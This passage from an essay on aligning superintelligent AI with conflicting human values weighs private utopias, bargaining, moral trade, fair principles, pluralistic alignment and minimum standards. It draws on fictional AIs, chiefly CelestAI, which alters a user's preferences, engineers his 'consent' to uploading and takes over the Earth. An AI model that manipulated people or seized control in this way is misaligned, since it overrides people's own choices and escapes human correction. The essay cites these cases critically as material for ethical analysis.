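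One superintelligence would still have to run the hardware and divide resources among the universes. Yampolskiy argues that the damage from an AI failure would stay inside one simulation, which may be true of an AI that manages a single universe but not of the one that manages them all. He also expects some people with extreme preferences to try to sabotage other universes, and he leaves the problem of stopping them to future work.

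Yampolskiy thinks owners should probably forget they are in a simulation, in case they come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. Most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself. Yampolskiy's plan would deny such people something they value and hide the loss from them. The AI could instead let them remember that they are in a simulation, as David does in Equestria.

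Yampolskiy suggests checking whether a universe suits its owner by asking them, showing them recordings of themselves from outside, and letting them try other universes. Lars would probably rate Equestria highly on each test, because CelestAI has altered what he enjoys. Yampolskiy assumes that a well-aligned AI would not tamper with its owner to get a better score, and he admits that measures of satisfaction are easy to abuse.

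### Caring about other people's worlds

Yampolskiy claims that his proposal is better for everyone except those who want other people's values served less well. That exception covers more than spiteful people. It includes anyone who thinks that nobody should be free to torture a conscious mind, and a mother who believes that uploading is death but whose daughter wants to upload. Improving their own worlds would not give them what they want.

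The other inhabitants of these worlds may matter too. Yampolskiy describes them as non-playing characters, who would act like people without experiencing anything. Such characters couldn't suffer, if an AI can build them. But somebody who wants friends may want conscious ones, and would find a mindless Butterscotch a kind of fraud. If Butterscotch is conscious, she has values of her own and a claim to a world that suits her. She would probably choose to live with David, but CelestAI designed her to make that choice.

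In an online discussion with Wei Dai, another participant defended private utopias as the least people could expect if alignment went reasonably well. The AI would isolate each utopia from the others as much as its owner wished, and groups who agreed on one could share it. Dai pointed out that competition for status takes up a huge part of people's lives, and was not sure how it would work in isolation. Some owners might also simulate their enemies to punish them, or create low-status people to lord over.

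The other participant would forbid anyone to simulate existing people without their consent, but would let owners create new people to look down on. The participant admitted this could be bad. They had low confidence in their description of their own ideal world, but said it would have adventures that sometimes end badly, no permanent death, and a leading role for themselves. Not everyone can have high status among equals, so the obvious way to give it to everyone is to fill each world with people of lower status.

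Dai also worried about waste. A utilitarian might want to use every galaxy to produce as much happiness as possible, and most private utopias would use their resources far less efficiently. Dai's rough guess was that this future would lie about halfway between paperclips and the utilitarian ideal on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that paperclips are worth 1 and the ideal is worth 10²⁰. The halfway point is then 10¹⁰, which as a share of the ideal is

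10¹⁰ / 10²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in ten billion. A utilitarian would find private utopias almost as disappointing as paperclips.

The other participant did not mind disappointing utilitarians, because hardly anyone is one and a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill everybody to make happier minds from their atoms. That is a good reply to someone who wants an AI to maximise only happiness, but Dai was not asking for that. Dai thought some view close to utilitarianism had a significant chance of being right, and did not want the future to turn out badly when judged by whatever values people reach after more thought.

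Another participant expected people to start in private utopias and improve them as they learned more. Dai was less hopeful because people might ask an AI to protect their current beliefs from doubt.

Separate worlds also leave some shared decisions unsettled. An AI could build a perfect copy of Jerusalem for every group that wants the city, but several groups may want the original. People who leave their world need somewhere to go, and on Iceman's Earth there would soon be little to go back to. Somebody also has to decide how much of the universe the owners may turn into hardware, since separate worlds alone would not save the aliens.

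### Bargaining and trade

People who care about each other's worlds can try to bargain. Each side refuses any offer worse than what it would get if talks failed. This can give a different result from voting or adding up everybody's preferences.

Suppose 40 percent of people are enthusiastic about Equestria, 40 percent are lukewarm and 20 percent object. Together they can keep today's world, let CelestAI run everything, or live in separate worlds that anyone is free to leave. Each group scores these futures, with today's world at 0. The numbers are invented.

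| Future | Enthusiasts (40%) | Lukewarm (40%) | Objectors (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CelestAI for everyone | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| Separate worlds with an exit | 9 | 7 | 4 |

In a vote between CelestAI and today's world, CelestAI wins with 80 percent, although half of its supporters barely prefer it. Weighting each group's score by its size gives

CelestAI: 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.8

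Separate worlds: 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2

An AI that maximised the sum would therefore choose separate worlds. Bargaining from today's world excludes CelestAI, because the objectors would lose 5 points, and allows separate worlds, because every group gains. It also doesn't need a common scale for different people's preferences, since it depends only on whether each group does better or worse than it would without a deal.

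Voters would also choose separate worlds if that option were on the ballot, since 60 percent prefer it to CelestAI. The three methods agree largely because the objectors don't mind what happens in worlds they never visit.

Now suppose that they do mind, because they believe some owners will mistreat conscious ponies, and that they score separate worlds at −1 instead of 4. The sum falls only to 6.2, so an AI that maximised it would still choose separate worlds. But the objectors would now do better if talks failed, so bargaining leaves everyone in today's world, where people still die of old age. The objectors, who are a fifth of humanity, each avoid losing one point by blocking a gain of 7 to 9 points for each of the others.

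The groups could look for a better offer, such as one that forbids owners to create conscious beings in order to hurt them. This ban lowers the scores of the enthusiasts and the lukewarm by one point each, but raises the objectors' score to 2. The scores are then 8, 6 and 2, and every group prefers the offer to today's world. The sum is 6.0, slightly lower than without the ban, so an AI that maximised the sum would leave the ban out. An AI that needed all three groups to agree would have to include the ban or something like it.

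In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse call deals between people with different values "moral trade". In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so he starts recycling and she stops littering. On a larger scale, people with conventional ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, which would answer much of Dai's worry about waste. A minority who cared about digital minds could offer everyone else something in return for treating those minds well, as long as doing so took little sacrifice.

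Trade works best when one side is easy to satisfy, or when both can get what they want from the same resources. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom might both be content with a society of blissful, wise people. But people who want as much as possible of competing things have little to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Each would probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

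The terms people can get from a bargain depend on what happens if it fails. If the alternative is extinction, and every group scores that at −10, even CelestAI is an improvement for the objectors. If the enthusiasts have already built CelestAI and will switch it on unless somebody makes them a better offer, the veto passes from the objectors to the enthusiasts, who score separate worlds one point lower than CelestAI. The other groups could offer them something to make up the difference, but that would reward them for having built CelestAI first.

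Threats can also distort a bargain. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threats could destroy much of the future's value even if people rarely carried them out, because many moral views count bad things more heavily than good ones. An owner who threatened to fill a private world with suffering ponies would put the same pressure on the objectors.

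Real bargaining would involve far more than three groups. In the forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a researcher who had studied evolutionary psychology for 30 years doubted that AI could serve humans in general when their interests conflict. A commenter replied that the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone, for example by saving someone dying of cancer. The researcher answered that people can't even agree to spend much public money on longevity research, and that billions regard death as natural and necessary.

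If each of eight billion people had a veto, probably no change would be approved. A bargain therefore has to require approval from almost everyone rather than from everyone, which leaves a small enough minority as unprotected as it would be under majority rule.

The person who defended private utopias to Dai proposed a looser test. A plan should be much better than paperclips for the vast majority of people and for the most powerful parties, and good enough that starting a war or an AI race for something better would not be worth it. Objectors who score separate worlds at −1 would probably not go to war over one point, so a plan for separate worlds would pass. The weakness of this test is that people who are more willing to fight can demand more.

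### Principles that rivals could accept

A deal that everyone accepts may still be unfair, because the strong can usually get more out of a bargain than the weak. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for principles that people could regard as fair while still disagreeing about morality. He argues that even someone who had discovered the true moral theory would be unlikely to persuade everybody else by evidence and reasoning, so building an AI around that theory would mean imposing it on them.

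People may already support some of the same principles for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think human life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. Enthusiasts and horrified readers could probably both accept a right to be free from bodily interference, and that right would require much stricter rules on consent than Hanna's.

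But rights of this kind only rule things out, so they give an AI little guidance on what to aim for. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support around the world. They also might not help the horrified readers, since CelestAI could present uploading as the best health care available.

Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including justice and privacy, but interpreted them differently. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, while Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the debate.

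Rawls also asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control over it, and might want it to do the most for whoever is worst off.

In the three-group example, somebody behind the veil has a 20 percent chance of being an objector. If they multiply each score by its probability and add the results, they get the weighted sums again, and will choose separate worlds even when the objectors score them at −1. If they care most about the worst-off group, they will rank separate worlds with the ban first, today's world second, and separate worlds without the ban last.

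An objector who thinks uploading is killing might refuse to reason from behind the veil. They could say that choosing a future without knowing that uploading kills is like choosing a drink without knowing which one is poisoned. A supporter of the veil can reply that everyone feels this way about their own convictions, and somebody has to decide between them. That is a good reason not to let the objector decide alone, but it probably won't convince them that the choice was fair.

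Gabriel's remaining option is to combine people's views by a formula or a vote. Individual preferences are often inconsistent, and the economist Kenneth Arrow and others have shown that every rule for combining people's rankings breaks some condition that seems mild and reasonable. With a vote, people at least endorse the result themselves. But they must first decide who may vote and how, which may itself take a vote.

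Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. Principles that humans agreed on today might protect every human but not Butterscotch. CEV is supposed to correct such mistakes, whereas fair principles would need a way for people to amend them, and ponies who are content won't ask for changes.

### Different answers for different people

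An AI that advises people one at a time doesn't have to give them all the same answer, and researchers working on "pluralistic alignment" try to make use of this. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe three forms of pluralistic alignment that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable views. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer about as often as people in a population would. Under steerable pluralism, it can take on a particular outlook when asked.

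Suppose Síofra asks such a model whether to emigrate to Equestria. It could give the case for going and the case for staying. If 55 percent of people would go, it could instead say yes 55 percent of the time. Or she could ask it to answer as a transhumanist would, and then as a Catholic would. Seeing both cases would probably help her most, while answers that match the split in public opinion would be more useful to someone studying that opinion.

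These methods work for advice because Síofra can follow the advice she gets without changing the advice anyone else gets. CelestAI can't turn the galaxy into hardware for 55 percent of people and leave it alone for the rest. It could decide at random, with a 55 percent chance of going ahead, but those who lost would be no better off than if they had lost a vote.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies stay together despite disagreement because people have ways to prevent and resolve conflict. They reject the idea, which they associate with CEV, that people share a deep goal and quarrel only because they misunderstand it. Norms are one way to manage conflict. People enforce them by showing approval and disapproval, and they depend on the setting. For example, an assistant for fantasy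 game writers should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten.

An AI that had learned such norms would probably handle consent better than CelestAI does. Most people know that a drunk man's yes to an irreversible operation doesn't count, and language models learn much of this common sense from human writing. Leibo and colleagues recall that safety researchers once thought it would be hard to make a cleaning robot throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Language models can already make this distinction, because they have learned that a phone is more likely to belong to someone.

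Norms are less help with the decision to build Equestria, because no norms exist for uploading a whole species. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can also sustain bad behaviour. And disapproval works only on someone who has a reason to care about it, as a man shunned by his neighbours does. People who shun CelestAI are the ones left alone, as everyone around them uploads.

In their 2025 paper on the Axiom of Rational Convergence, Leibo and colleagues compare progress to sewing a quilt. In their account, people with very different outlooks keep inventing and maintaining arrangements that let them live together. This fairly describes how many societies manage religious differences. It is much harder to apply to an irreversible decision, because people can mend an arrangement only while they can still change it. Anyone who shares their view has a strong reason to oppose an AI that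 makes its first settlement permanent, even if that settlement consists of separate worlds.

### A shared floor

Kazeev and Phan think an AI should not adapt to every value people hold. In a survey they cite, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. They also cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 around the world suffer violent discipline in a given month. An AI that matched local attitudes would help keep such practices going.

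One proposal would hold every AI to a fixed minimum standard. The AI would aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Lawfulness here mainly means supporting predictable rules that apply to everyone, so the AI would not help with a bribe even where bribery is normal.

Above the floor, it should adapt to local conventions on matters such as language and date formats. On real trade-offs, such as the one between individualism and collectivism, it should present the range of reasonable views and consider the user's culture when it gives advice.

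Critics could say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition. They reply that people can check each part against something other than its popularity, for example by comparing a claim with the facts or a plan with its results. They also argue that accurate information and predictable rules help with almost any goal. People with very different values therefore have a reason to accept the floor, unless their goals depend on keeping others ignorant.

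CelestAI would pass some of these tests. It is extremely competent, and it could steer Lars by arranging his circumstances without lying to him. Kazeev and Phan allow an honest AI to choose what to emphasise and when to reveal it, as a doctor might, and a superintelligence could do a great deal with that freedom. They also say that an AI should not help anyone turn intelligence into arbitrary power, a rule that might have stopped CelestAI from taking over the Earth. But the floor leaves open most of what divides the readers, such as how much happiness to give up for contact with reality.

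Kazeev and Phan's floor is stricter about lies than CEV. An AI following CEV could tell Hanna that she had not made a terrible mistake, even if she had, as long as idealized people would approve. The floor would forbid that lie regardless of what people would want.

AI companies already combine fixed limits with adaptation to the user. According to Kazeev and Phan, today's leading assistants will draft a persuasive sales pitch but won't invent a customer's testimonial. Companies write rules for their models' behaviour in documents called model specifications, and some train a model to criticise its own answers against a list of principles. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment* that companies use such methods mostly to prevent harm, but could also use them to encourage virtues. A company can rewrite its rules when people object to the results, which Lawrence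 could not do with Prime Intellect.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare this to a change in psychology, which focused on mental illness for most of the twentieth century and only later began to study scientifically what helps people live well. They recognize that people disagree about what a good life is, and that an AI with a fixed idea of it could easily become paternalistic. So they want individuals and communities to choose what their AI aims at, and many institutions, rather than one, to oversee the technology.

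They suggest that some people might want an AI that simply follows instructions, while others might want one that looks after their long-term development. If these AIs became all-powerful, the first group would get something like Prime Intellect and the second something like CelestAI. Someone who chose the obedient AI could still end up in Caroline's black hole, and someone who chose the guiding one could end up like Lars.

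Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals that someone else imposes. Lars authorised both his upload and the change to his brain, but CelestAI had arranged the circumstances in which he did so. For a person's choice of AI to count as their own, they would at least have to be able to leave and to hear about the alternatives from someone other than the AI.
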